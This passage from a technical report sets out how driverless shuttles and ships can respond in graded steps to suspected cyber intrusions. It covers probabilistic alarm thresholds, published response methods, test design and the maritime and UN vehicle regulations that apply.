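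Automation does not completely remove the problem, because people can still switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single unnecessary manoeuvre would make pilots turn off the ground-avoidance system and so lose its protection in a real emergency. An operator can include this risk in *H*. Suppose the shuttles' automatic protections prevent 1,000 units of harm a year, and each false slowdown has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading managers to switch them off for a year. This adds 1 unit to *H* and raises the threshold for slowing from 0.1% to 0.43%, so one alarm is no longer enough to justify slowing. Before relying on a low threshold, the operator therefore needs to make slowing gentle enough for passengers and staff to tolerate several times a day.

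## Raising the response in steps as suspicion grows

With the illustrative figures, one alarm justifies slowing a shuttle but not stopping it. More evidence usually follows within seconds, when a second detector either raises an alarm or does not. An operator can decide in advance which action suits each level of suspicion, so that the shuttle can move from one action to the next automatically.

With the costs already estimated for the shuttles, slowing is the best action from a belief of 0.1% up to about 1.6%, pulling over is best from there to 7.5%, and stopping in the lane is best above that. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) proves that a series of thresholds like this can be optimal for a defender of a computer network who has a limited number of responses. The threshold for the next response stays the same or rises each time the defender uses one.

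### Updating the belief

The easiest way to update a belief is to express it as odds, which are the probability of an intrusion divided by the probability of no intrusion. Each new piece of evidence then multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | intrusion) ÷ P(evidence | no intrusion)

The last two terms form the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is during an intrusion than without one.

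After one alarm, the belief that an intrusion is under way is 0.15%, or odds of about 1 to 667. Suppose the shuttle has a second detector that uses different sensors and raises an alarm in 90% of intrusions and in 0.9% of checks without one. Its alarm is 100 times as likely during an intrusion, so if it also goes off, the odds rise to 100 to 667, a belief of 13%. Stopping in the lane then prevents an expected 104 units of harm and causes 20, for a net benefit of 84, compared with 73 for pulling over.

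The table shows how other evidence would change the response after the first alarm.

| Evidence after the first alarm (illustrative) | Likelihood ratio | New belief | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second alarm, independent sensors | 100 | 13% | Stop in lane |
| Second alarm, some sensors shared | 20 | 2.9% | Pull over |
| Second alarm, same main input | 5 | 0.74% | Keep slow |
| Second detector stays silent | 0.1 | 0.015% | Return to normal speed |

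On its own, this second detector would be useless, because it would raise about 3,240 false alarms in 360,000 checks a day. It works well here because the shuttle uses it only after the first detector raises an alarm. In a year, it would confirm about 14 of the 1,316 first alarms, and nearly two of those would be real intrusions.

If the shuttles stop when the second detector confirms an alarm and otherwise return to normal speed, the total harm is about 1,440 units a year, including harm from the actions themselves. Slowing at every alarm gives 1,994, and never responding gives 2,190. The 1,440 figure assumes that the second alarm comes early enough for the stop to work.

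### Choosing from a scored list

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* cites a survey of detectors for in-vehicle networks based on generative AI, all of which stopped at detection. The REACT prototype by Hamad and colleagues adds the missing part, a program that chooses a response on board:

1. The detector reports where the attack came from, what it affects and what it has done. REACT recognises five results, such as altered behaviour or an unavailable system. Because it groups attacks by result, it can respond to a kind of attack that nobody has seen before.
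2. REACT scores the attack's impact by adding up values of 0, 1, 10 or 100 for safety, finances, operation, privacy and the vehicle's surroundings. The prototype represents the surroundings by speed alone.
3. It picks out suitable responses from a catalogue of 33, each with a score for cost and another for benefit.
4. It selects one and checks whether the vehicle can carry it out. If not, it selects another.
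5. After a set time, it asks the detector whether the attack is continuing. If so, it cuts the benefit scores of the failed response, usually tenfold, and chooses again.

The team compared three ways of choosing a response in two simulated attacks. In one, altered camera images affected the acceleration of a car travelling at 70 km/h. In the other, an attacker extracted information from a parked car's entertainment system.

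The first method chose the most beneficial response whose cost was lower than the attack's impact. For the camera attack, it began by putting the car into a safe mode. The second chose the lowest-cost response and did not consider benefit, so it kept choosing the same response after every failure instead of escalating. The third combined the scores into a weighted total and sometimes picked a response whose cost exceeded the attack's impact. Hamad and colleagues prefer the first method for the main response and would use the second only for follow-up measures, such as alerting a security centre.

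The vehicle's speed did not change which response each method chose, even though the impact score for the camera attack rose from 200 at a standstill to 300 at 100 km/h. For a shuttle, stopping is far more dangerous on a fast road, so the penalty assigned to each response would also have to change with speed.

REACT also makes no allowance for false alarms. An operator could correct this by multiplying the impact by the belief that an attack is under way. At 70 km/h, a belief of 0.15% would reduce the camera attack's impact from 210 to about 0.3, so only responses with a cost score of zero would pass. REACT's scores are too coarse for setting exact thresholds, but the correction would prevent it from entering safe mode in response to a single weak alarm.

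REACT selects a response within a shuttle's time budget, but this does not count the time needed to carry out the response, because the researchers have not yet built that part for the vehicle's individual computers.

### Reacting to damage or resetting early

REACT responds as soon as the detector reports an attack, but sometimes it is better to wait. In *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, Kreidl (2025) works out when waiting is better. The manuscript dates from 2010, and Kreidl posted it in September 2025.

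In the model, a system is normal, under attack or failed. At each time step, the defender can wait, defend or reset the system. The result depends on four probabilities and four costs:

| Event or action | Probability per step | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An attack begins, and each step under attack has a cost | *p*A | *c*A |
| An attack succeeds, and each further step in failure has a cost | *p*F | *c*F |
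| A defence ends an attack | *p*D | *c*D |
| A reset repairs a failed system | *p*R | *c*R |

Kreidl shows that the best policy is always to wait while the system is normal and to reset it after a failure. That leaves only the choice of whether to wait, defend or reset during an attack.

If a reset always repairs a failure, waiting is better than resetting early when

*c*A ÷ *c*R < *p*A ÷ (1 + *p*A)

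Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of beginning at each step and a reset causes a loss of 20 units. Waiting is then better if each step under attack causes a loss of less than about 1.8 units. Frequent attacks favour waiting because a system that resets early soon comes under attack again. The speed of the attack, *p*F, does not affect this comparison.

If each step under attack costs 1 unit and the attack has a 20% chance of succeeding at each step, the long-run average cost per step is 1.56 units for waiting and 1.82 for resetting early. A defence that ends the attack 30% of the time would be worth using only if each use cost less than about 5.2 units.

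The answer changes when a reset can fail. Resetting early is then always better than waiting, whatever the costs, if

*p*R < *p*F ÷ (*p*F + *p*A)

When attacks are rare and fast, the right-hand side is close to 1. For the shuttles, an intrusion begins in about one minute out of 60 million and could cause a crash within that minute. Waiting could be better only if a reset failed to repair the damage less than once in 60 million times, but no reset can undo a collision. Waiting for damage might be reasonable for the passenger information screen, because an operator can restore it cheaply and reliably.

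These results assume perfect detectors, so an "early" reset in the model always follows a real attack. A shuttle that reset at every alarm would interrupt about 1,314 healthy trips a year. Kreidl discusses but does not solve an extension to imperfect detectors, in which the defender acts on a belief updated from past alarms and actions. The model therefore supports acting early when an attack is nearly certain, but not when the defender puts its probability at 0.15%.

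### Testing a suspect sensor

A machine can sometimes gather better evidence by making a small movement and checking how its sensors respond. In April 2026, Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, presented a method that keeps a separate belief about each sensor:

1. Engineers map which sensors contribute to each estimate. In the test, a wheel encoder and a camera both helped to measure a cart's position, so a false position could come from either.
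2. A detector checks each estimate, and its alarms update the belief about every sensor that contributes to it.
3. When the belief that a sensor is under attack lies between 50% and 59%, the controller makes a probing movement. It chooses the push for which the predictions with and without that sensor differ most, provided the machine would stay safe under both.
4. The next reading updates the belief through the likelihood ratio.
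5. The system disables sensors it no longer trusts and recalculates its recent state from stored readings without them.

Andersson and Dán tested this on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with 50 ten-second runs for each attack. The attacks added constant errors to one or more of three sensors. When an attack on the encoder lasted half a second, some of the five comparison methods kept the pole up. In the longer attacks, all five failed every time, while the new method failed much less often because it could keep using the sensors that still worked correctly. Several of the others relied on predictions that became less accurate as the attack continued.

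Probing helped most when the attacks affected several sensors. In one scenario, the attack on the encoder ended a second before the attack on the motion sensor. The method stopped treating the encoder as suspect sooner with probing than without it.

The researchers set the range for probing by tuning the method against simulated attacks of fixed strength. When they tuned it on runs without attacks, it almost never probed. The same could happen in a new fleet with no record of attacks, unless the operator staged attacks for tuning.

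A shuttle could probe for false speed readings by braking gently for half a second. If an attacker were replaying old readings, they would not show the expected drop. But braking would not reveal a constant error added to genuine readings, because the altered readings would still fall by the right amount. Andersson and Dán's probes can expose such errors only because the effect of a push on the cart depends on the system's state, such as the angle of the pole. The method also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the commands or the software.

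After one alarm, the estimated probability of an attack on the shuttle is far below 50%, but a probe that causes little disruption is still worthwhile if its result could change the response. At an estimate of 0.74%, a mismatch that was 20 times more likely during an attack than otherwise would raise the probability to 13%, which is high enough to justify a stop.

### Blending protection into normal driving

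A vehicle can gradually give a protective action more influence over its driving, instead of switching from one action to another. *RAIL* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in the simulated car that intervened too often when it was not penalized for doing so.

RAIL uses three warning signs, or cues, each scored from 0 to 1. They are the difference between the planned and actual steering, the closeness of a collision, and how unusual the readings from the lidar (laser scanner) are. If the scores are *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, and their weights are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, the overall risk score is

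1 − (1 − *w*₁*r*₁)(1 − *w*₂*r*₂)(1 − *w*₃*r*₃)

Once the score passes the 0.3 threshold, the car follows a mixture of its normal command and a protective one, such as extra braking:

command = (1 − *α*) × normal command + *α* × protective command

The share *α* increases with the risk. RAIL learns which action to choose by checking whether a person had to take over soon afterwards.

*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* reports tests of two attacks, each lasting 5 seconds and recurring every 30 seconds. The first changed the steering or acceleration command by up to half its full range. The second made the lidar report a false obstacle 4 metres ahead. The table uses the paper's results to compare RAIL with HAIM, an earlier method that learns from a human mentor.

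| Attack and method | Trips completed safely | Successful attacks | Trips with a human takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected commands, RAIL | 68% | 34% | 37% |
| Injected commands, HAIM | 62% | 65% | 74% |
| False lidar obstacle, RAIL | 80% | 11% | 3% |
| False lidar obstacle, HAIM | 77% | 20% | 17% |

RAIL roughly halved the share of successful attacks in both cases but completed only slightly more trips. For injected commands, the shares of safe trips and successful attacks add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of the same set of trips. Comparing the methods is therefore more informative than any single figure.

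People also took over in 37% of the trips with injected commands, which would be impossible on a shuttle with no driver. The attacker could change commands before they reached RAIL's safety layer but could not alter the layer itself, so the results do not show what would happen if an intruder altered it.

The risk score is easy to misread because its weights add up to 1. With equal weights, one cue at its maximum gives a score of only 0.33, and all three at their maximum give 0.70. If an operator read the score as a probability and set the threshold at 0.5, a single cue could never trigger a response, and no combination of cues could reach a threshold of 0.75.

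RAIL weights the steering cue at 0.3, the collision cue at 0.4 and the lidar cue at 0.3, and it responds when the weighted sum exceeds 0.3. The collision cue can trigger a response alone once it passes 0.75. A steering or lidar cue at its maximum only reaches the threshold, so another cue must also rise at least slightly. Even a small increase in the threshold would stop RAIL from responding to a steering or lidar attack until another cue had risen noticeably.

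One solution is to drop the rule that the weights must add up to 1. If each weight were 0.9, any single cue could raise the score to 0.9. The operator would then have to measure how often normal driving produced high scores and set the threshold accordingly.

In tests without attacks, removing the collision cue lowered RAIL's share of successful trips from 85% to 67%, while removing the lidar cue instead lowered it only to 83%. Much of RAIL's benefit in normal driving therefore comes from watching for collisions, which requires no evidence of an intrusion.

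### Keeping the response steady

If the belief hovers around 1.6%, a shuttle could repeatedly start to pull over and then return to its lane, which may be more dangerous than either pulling over or staying in its lane. The system can avoid this by making a response harder to cancel than to start. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* recommends a minimum dwell time, so that the safety controller can stabilise the machine before handing back control. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds a physical margin by returning control to the main controller only when the machine is well inside the region where the safety controller can stabilise it.

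A shuttle might begin pulling over when the estimated probability of an intrusion reached 1.6%, but cancel only if the probability fell below 0.8% and at least 30 seconds had passed. Once it had started to cross another lane, it would finish the manoeuvre unless the way ahead was blocked.

Ben Othmane and colleagues propose a latching brake alarm, which never cancels itself. It prevents an attacker from releasing the brakes by making the data look normal again, but on the shuttles it would turn all 3.6 daily false alarms into full stops. It is better to reserve permanent responses for stops that follow strong evidence and let mild responses expire.

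### Acting before time runs out

A second alarm is useless if it comes after the safe window. With parked cars 1 metre away, the shuttle's window is 0.71 seconds. If the first alarm comes after 0.35 seconds and the safety controller needs 0.2 seconds to take over, only 0.16 seconds remain to wait for the second alarm.

A mild first response may not gain much time once an attack has begun. Suppose the first alarm causes separate hardware to halve the sideways acceleration the attacker can command, and this limit takes effect after 0.55 seconds. By then, the shuttle is already moving sideways at 1.1 metres per second, so the window grows only from 0.71 to 0.77 seconds.

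The operator should therefore give each action a deadline, equal to the safe window minus the switching time. If a second alarm could not arrive before the deadline, the shuttle should immediately take the best action for its current belief. At a belief of 0.15%, that action is still only to slow down, so protection against a fast attack has to come from a Simplex controller that reacts to the shuttle's position and speed, or from limits that are always in force. Where a permanent speed cap has extended the window to 2.8 seconds, the shuttle has time to consult a second detector.

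### Counting related alarms once

When two detectors use the same wheel-speed sensor, one pothole can set off both. Suppose that after a false alarm from the first detector, the second also sounds 18% of the time, instead of 0.9%. Its alarm is then only five times as likely during an attack as without one, and the estimated probability of an attack rises to 0.74%. If the operator mistakenly treated the alarm as 100 times as likely during an attack, the shuttles would make about 237 unnecessary stops in the lane each year instead of 12.

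Repeated alarms from one detector are also correlated, because a CUSUM total that has just crossed its threshold is likely to still be high at the next reading. Andersson and Dán allow for this by giving the detector a different false-alarm rate when it has just raised an alarm than when it has not. If the chance of another false alarm were 50% and the chance of another correct one 95%, the second alarm would raise the belief only from 0.15% to 0.28%. Treating it as independent evidence, with the original factor of 90,000, would raise the belief to 99%.

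Some earlier work on combining alerts assumed that detectors were independent and had known error rates, according to *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018). Other methods allow for partial dependence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) describes a filter that separates each source's independent errors from errors that may be related to other sources' errors.

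The shuttle operator can measure how much the two detectors' false alarms depend on each other by adding the second detector to the month-long trial run. Among about 108 false alarms from the first detector, the second would sound about once if the factor were 100, but about 19 times if it were five. The operator would still need staged attacks to find out whether an attacker could deliberately set off both detectors, because the false alarms only show how ordinary disturbances affect them.

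### Using people without waiting for them

A person may be able to judge an alarm better than software can, but not within a fraction of a second. Even when people have more time, decisions can pile up, as Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests in San Francisco showed. Sending everything to a remote security centre adds further delays because, as Hamad and colleagues point out, each vehicle can collect terabytes of data and attackers may target the connection.

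The shuttle should therefore not need anyone's permission to move to a stronger response, whether that is slowing, pulling over or stopping. After a stop, a person can decide whether it may resume driving. Slowing can end automatically if, for example, two minutes pass without further evidence of an intrusion. With the independent second detector, specialists would handle about 14 stops a year instead of 1,316 alarms. If a cluster of alarms still overwhelmed them, they could start with the stopped shuttles causing the most harm, such as those blocking a fast road or a hospital entrance.

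## Testing the plan and meeting the rules

A plan for responding to intrusions depends on predictions about how often machines will halt unnecessarily, how quickly a compromised machine will reach a safe state, and how much harm will occur before then. Someone has to check these predictions before passengers rely on them. Rules for ships and road vehicles require some evidence for them, but let builders and operators set most of the numbers.

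### What to measure

An operator needs four measurements because a plan can do well on one and badly on another. For example, shuttles with their detectors disconnected would never halt for a false alarm, but they would get no warning of a real intrusion.

| Measurement | How to get it | What can make the result look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary halts per vehicle-hour | Log and investigate every halt in normal service | Leaving out halts that the operator blames on a faulty sensor or the network |
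| Time from intrusion to minimal-risk condition | Stage attacks and time each step | Reporting the average without the slowest cases |
| Harm during the fallback | Count collisions, near misses, injuries and minutes of blocked road | Testing only on an empty track |
| Harm when the alarm never comes | Stage attacks with the detector switched off | Letting a test driver brake |

The operator should record when the safety controller takes over as well as when the shuttle stops. At top speed, the shuttle takes 5.55 seconds to stop, including detection, switching and braking, if detection takes 0.35 seconds, and 5.81 seconds if detection takes 0.61 seconds. Although these totals are close, in the earlier example with parked cars 1 metre away, the shuttle hits the cars only when detection takes 0.61 seconds.

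Real fallbacks happen too rarely for the operator to measure how dangerous they are. With two independent detectors, alarms would stop the shuttles about 14 times a year. Even if none of those stops caused a collision, the true chance of a collision per stop could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. The operator therefore also needs track tests, simulations and a count of near misses.

A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested two measurements for recognising dangerous moments, using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. During a shuttle's fallback, the operator would also need these measurements for the vehicle behind.

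### How long a trial has to run

Suppose unnecessary halts occur independently, at an average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is exp(−*λn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*λ* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

To show that unnecessary halts happen less than once per 100,000 hours, the shuttles would have to drive about 300,000 hours without one. The full fleet would take 50 days to log those hours. A pilot fleet of ten shuttles would take almost seven years, so a small operator would need to combine its data with other operators' or accept a weaker claim.

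A fleet that meets the target can still fail this trial. With two independent detectors, the shuttles would make about 12 unnecessary stops a year, or 0.55 per 100,000 hours. They would have only about a one in five chance of running for 50 days without one. A longer trial can allow for some unnecessary stops.

| Unnecessary halts in the trial | Hours needed to show fewer than 1 per 100,000 | Days for the shuttle fleet |
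|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 50 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 79 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 105 |
| 5 | 1,051,000 | 175 |
| 12 | 1,944,000 | 324 |

The operator has to choose the length of the trial before it starts. A fleet whose true rate is exactly one per 100,000 hours has a 5% chance of passing a 50-day trial. If the operator keeps starting new trials until the fleet passes one, the chance of passing within a year rises to 30%, because a year has room for seven trials.

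The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same. An operator can learn little about driving on ice from fifty days of summer driving, and a faulty software update could halt 200 shuttles at once after months without a problem. After an update, the operator can run old sensor recordings through the new software to look for extra false alarms before the shuttles go back on the road. But the recordings can't show how other drivers would react to a halt.

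### Why missed intrusions need a different test

A long period without a known intrusion does not put a similar limit on future missed intrusions, because attackers, unlike potholes and gusts of wind, adapt to the detector. They may obtain a copy and practise until they can avoid it.

Staged attacks have the same limitation. If a detector caught all 300 attacks in a test, its true miss rate for attacks of that kind would probably be below 1%. But an attacker who found a method that evaded the detector could use it every time, and the miss rate for that method would be 100%.

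In an attack exercise, the operator asks skilled people to break into a shuttle and try to cause harm under controlled conditions. One success proves that a route exists, but a failure shows only that this team did not find one with the time, equipment and information it had. Failure after two days of attempts from outside the vehicle is much weaker evidence of security than failure after three months with the design documents and a spare shuttle. The team should also try to trigger unnecessary halts and prevent shuttles from restarting, since a real attacker may want either.

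With fault injection, engineers create the effects of a break-in directly, without carrying one out. They might falsify the speed reading, crash the main computer or hold the steering command at its maximum. They can repeat the test at many speeds and distances to see whether the fallback works, regardless of how an attacker might have got in.

Fault injection cannot show how likely an attack is, and it covers only the effects that engineers think of. Testing every combination of faults also becomes impractical. Three kinds of fault on each of 20 signals require 60 tests, and testing every pair of faults on different signals takes another 1,710. These combinations matter because an attacker can send a false command together with a false reading that hides the command's effect, while accidental faults rarely combine in this way.

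The case that a shuttle is safe after a missed intrusion should rest mainly on physical limits. The safe-window calculation does not require guessing the attacker's method, and tests can check its assumptions, such as how sharply the shuttle can turn and whether the safety controller's sensors are separate.

### What undetected messages do to a car

In *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Controls and Emergency Braking Systems*, Berdich and Groza simulated what happens when some false messages get past a car's detector. They used standard models of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, and automatic emergency braking. The simulated attacker sent random values, repeated old messages or blocked messages so that the last value stayed in force. In the tests with random values and repeated messages, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the false messages got through.

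Cruise control tolerated more missed messages than emergency braking. It avoided a collision when 5% or 10% of the random values got through. At 20%, attacks on four of its five signals caused collisions, with the car travelling at 65 to 94 km/h. Repeated messages caused no collisions at any of the tested rates. Blocking messages for up to half a second caused none either, but in further experiments, blocking them for 3.5 seconds did.

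In the emergency-braking test, a child ran into the road from behind parked cars. Without an attack, the car stopped in time. The table shows the speed at which the car hit the child when random values got through.

| Signal attacked | 5% undetected | 10% undetected | 20% undetected | 50% undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the child | No collision | 34 km/h | 45 km/h | 46 km/h |
| Relative speed | No collision | 38 km/h | 44 km/h | 49 km/h |
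| Braking | 30 km/h | 44 km/h | 44 km/h | 55 km/h |

Berdich and Groza suggest that catching 97.5% of random false messages would be acceptable, and that a loss of communication should last less than half a second. The first figure is an extrapolation, because the lowest miss rate they tested, 5%, caused a collision. In the braking test, communication losses of half a second caused collisions, while losses of a fifth of a second did not. They tested no durations in between, so the safe limit could be well below half a second.

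The paper reports one collision speed for each setting, although the attacks were random and another run could have ended differently. The attacks were not tested on a real car because that would have been too dangerous. When the models were linked to message traffic recorded from a real Hyundai, the extra messages did not change the results.

The 97.5% figure applies to individual messages, so it isn't comparable with the shuttle detector's 90% detection rate for whole intrusions. If a detector catches 95% of false messages, and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly catch at least one of the first few. In the simulations, the car only discarded the messages it caught and kept driving. A car that also switched to a safety controller early enough might avoid some of these collisions.

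The study also tested a simple defence inside the braking and cruise-control systems. If a new value differed too much from the previous one, the system kept the previous one. This prevented all the cruise-control collisions and all those caused by false braking signals, even when half the false messages got past the detector. It was less effective for the distance and relative speed used in emergency braking. With half the false messages undetected, the car still hit the child at 44 and 49 km/h.

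The defence worked against random values, which tend to jump, but an attacker could change a value gradually to avoid it. The results still show that no single limit on the miss rate suits a whole vehicle. An operator has to work out each function's limit from the harm that undetected messages could cause.

### The duty to fall back on ships

New ships already have to meet a rule on physical fallbacks after a cyberattack. The rule is requirement E26, *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members set technical standards for ships and inspect them. It is mandatory for ships contracted for construction on or after 1 July 2024. It covers passenger ships and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, as well as some other vessels.

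If a cyber incident prevents an onboard system or network from doing its job, clause 4.4.4 requires the affected system to fall back to a minimal-risk condition. The system may stop, disengage, hand control to another system or a person, or take other compensating action, so the ship does not always have to stop. The right choice can depend on the weather and on whether the ship is in port or on the open sea.

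E26 requires the fallback to happen "in a time frame adequate to keep the ship in a safe condition". It doesn't specify a number of seconds, so engineers have to calculate one from the ship's movement. If a ship is travelling at 8 metres per second towards rocks 2 kilometres away and needs 1.2 kilometres to stop, the fallback must take effect within 100 seconds.

To comply, the systems integrator, usually the shipyard, first specifies the safe state for each control function during design. Before the ship enters service, the integrator demonstrates to the classification society that the systems respond safely to cyber incidents, for example by keeping essential services running while the crew use other controls. The tests must include at least a denial-of-service attack, which blocks a system by flooding it with messages. The integrator can skip these tests if they were already done as part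 of the equipment's certification. If the systems later change, the shipowner has to repeat the demonstration at a special survey.

A flood of messages is easy to notice. In Berdich and Groza's simulations, blocking messages for half a second did much less damage than letting random values through. A system could therefore pass the minimum test and still be vulnerable to false commands. A reviewer should also ask for tests with false commands and false sensor readings.

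E26 also restricts what intrusion detectors can do. They are optional and must be "passive", meaning they cannot activate protective functions that might affect a system's performance. A false alarm therefore cannot stop the engines by itself, but the fallback then depends on a person or another mechanism acting in time.

IACS also requires a printed response plan that gives priority to options other than shutting down or switching to local control. Where local backup controls are mandatory, they must work without any network connection to other systems. A crewless ship would need automatic equivalents of these measures, because nobody on board could read the plan or operate the controls.

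### The new rules for driverless road vehicles

Draft UN Regulation No. 185 would set rules for approving automated driving systems in cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted it at its 22–26 June 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), but it is not yet in force. Under the United Nations notice of 30 July, it will count as formally adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, and it will not bind parties that object.

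The draft uses the term "mitigated risk condition" for what other standards call a minimal-risk condition. The new term fits a stop that reduces the risk without minimising it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance on how the fallback should end. The rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or exactly where it stops. Under the guidance, the vehicle should come to a complete stop with the parking brake on, and possibly its hazard lights. It could stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway or drive to the nearest parking space.

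Reasons for a fallback include collisions, faults, leaving the conditions the system can handle, a person's failure to take over when needed, and remote termination, where someone disables the automated driving from a distance. A British paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, raises open questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk and what must happen afterwards. An intrusion could lead to a fallback through a fault or remote termination, but if it causes no noticeable fault, someone first has to detect it.

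A fallback can reach the required condition and still be unsafe. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting rules, notes that a manufacturer must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when necessary. This requirement does not cover stops in unsafe places or conflicts with other road users on the way. A shuttle that stopped in the middle lane of a fast road could therefore count as a success under it. The operator should still record such cases.

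UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which is already in force, covers cybersecurity separately. It applies to any vehicle in its categories that has at least one electronic control unit, and those categories include all the vehicles that No. 185 would cover. Where both regulations apply, a driverless shuttle would need a secure design under No. 155 and a suitable fallback under No. 185.

Under No. 155, an approval authority checks the manufacturer's documents for measures to detect and respond to attacks. It also tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle, focusing on the highest risks. The manufacturer must keep monitoring vehicles on the road and deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe". The provisions on detection and response do not specify whether a vehicle should slow down, pull over or stop.

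### Whether the rules limit detector errors

None of these provisions sets a numerical limit on false alarms or missed intrusions. E26 prohibits a detector from directly causing a shutdown but does not limit how many alarms it can raise. Under No. 155, each approval authority chooses minimum performance levels and shares them with other authorities.

Draft No. 185 relies more on safety management, monitoring and a safety case than on pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in a meeting summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A parallel global regulation for countries with other approval systems takes a similar approach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's review of the March draft, found no objective, quantitative performance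 requirements. The draft says the system's driving must not cause a collision, but it doesn't set a permitted rate of unnecessary stops.

Guidance for applying the new rules is also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date. According to another British paper, some requirements in No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Approval alone will therefore not show that a fallback responds well to a false alarm or a missed intrusion. The operator has to choose limits for both and defend them in the safety case.

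### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who has to judge whether a plan is ready should ask for:

1. A definition of an unnecessary halt, with a log of every halt and the result of each investigation.
2. The hours driven with the current software and the 95% upper bound on unnecessary halts, from a trial whose length the operator fixed in advance.
3. The trigger threshold for each action, with the assumed costs and the range of base rates for which that action is still the best choice.
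4. The shortest safe window on each route, and the assumptions about speed, clearance and the attacker's control.
5. The slowest takeover times in staged attacks, separated by type of attack and compared with those windows.
6. The harm in staged attacks when the detector is off and only the safety controller and permanent limits protect people.
7. A list of the parts each fallback needs, with fault-injection results for each part and for the most dangerous combinations.
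8. A report from an attack team that did not build the system, including the access and time it had and any weaknesses that remain open.
9. Records of collisions, near misses and blocked roads during fallbacks, including stops that met the formal definition of success.
10. A rehearsal of many vehicles halting at once, with the usual number of remote staff and recovery crews.
11. The procedure for returning a vehicle to service, including who decides and what they check after a suspected false alarm.
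12. The certificates and test results that the relevant rules require, along with any performance levels the approval authority has set.
13. A list of changes that require new tests, such as a software update, a faster route or a new method of attack.
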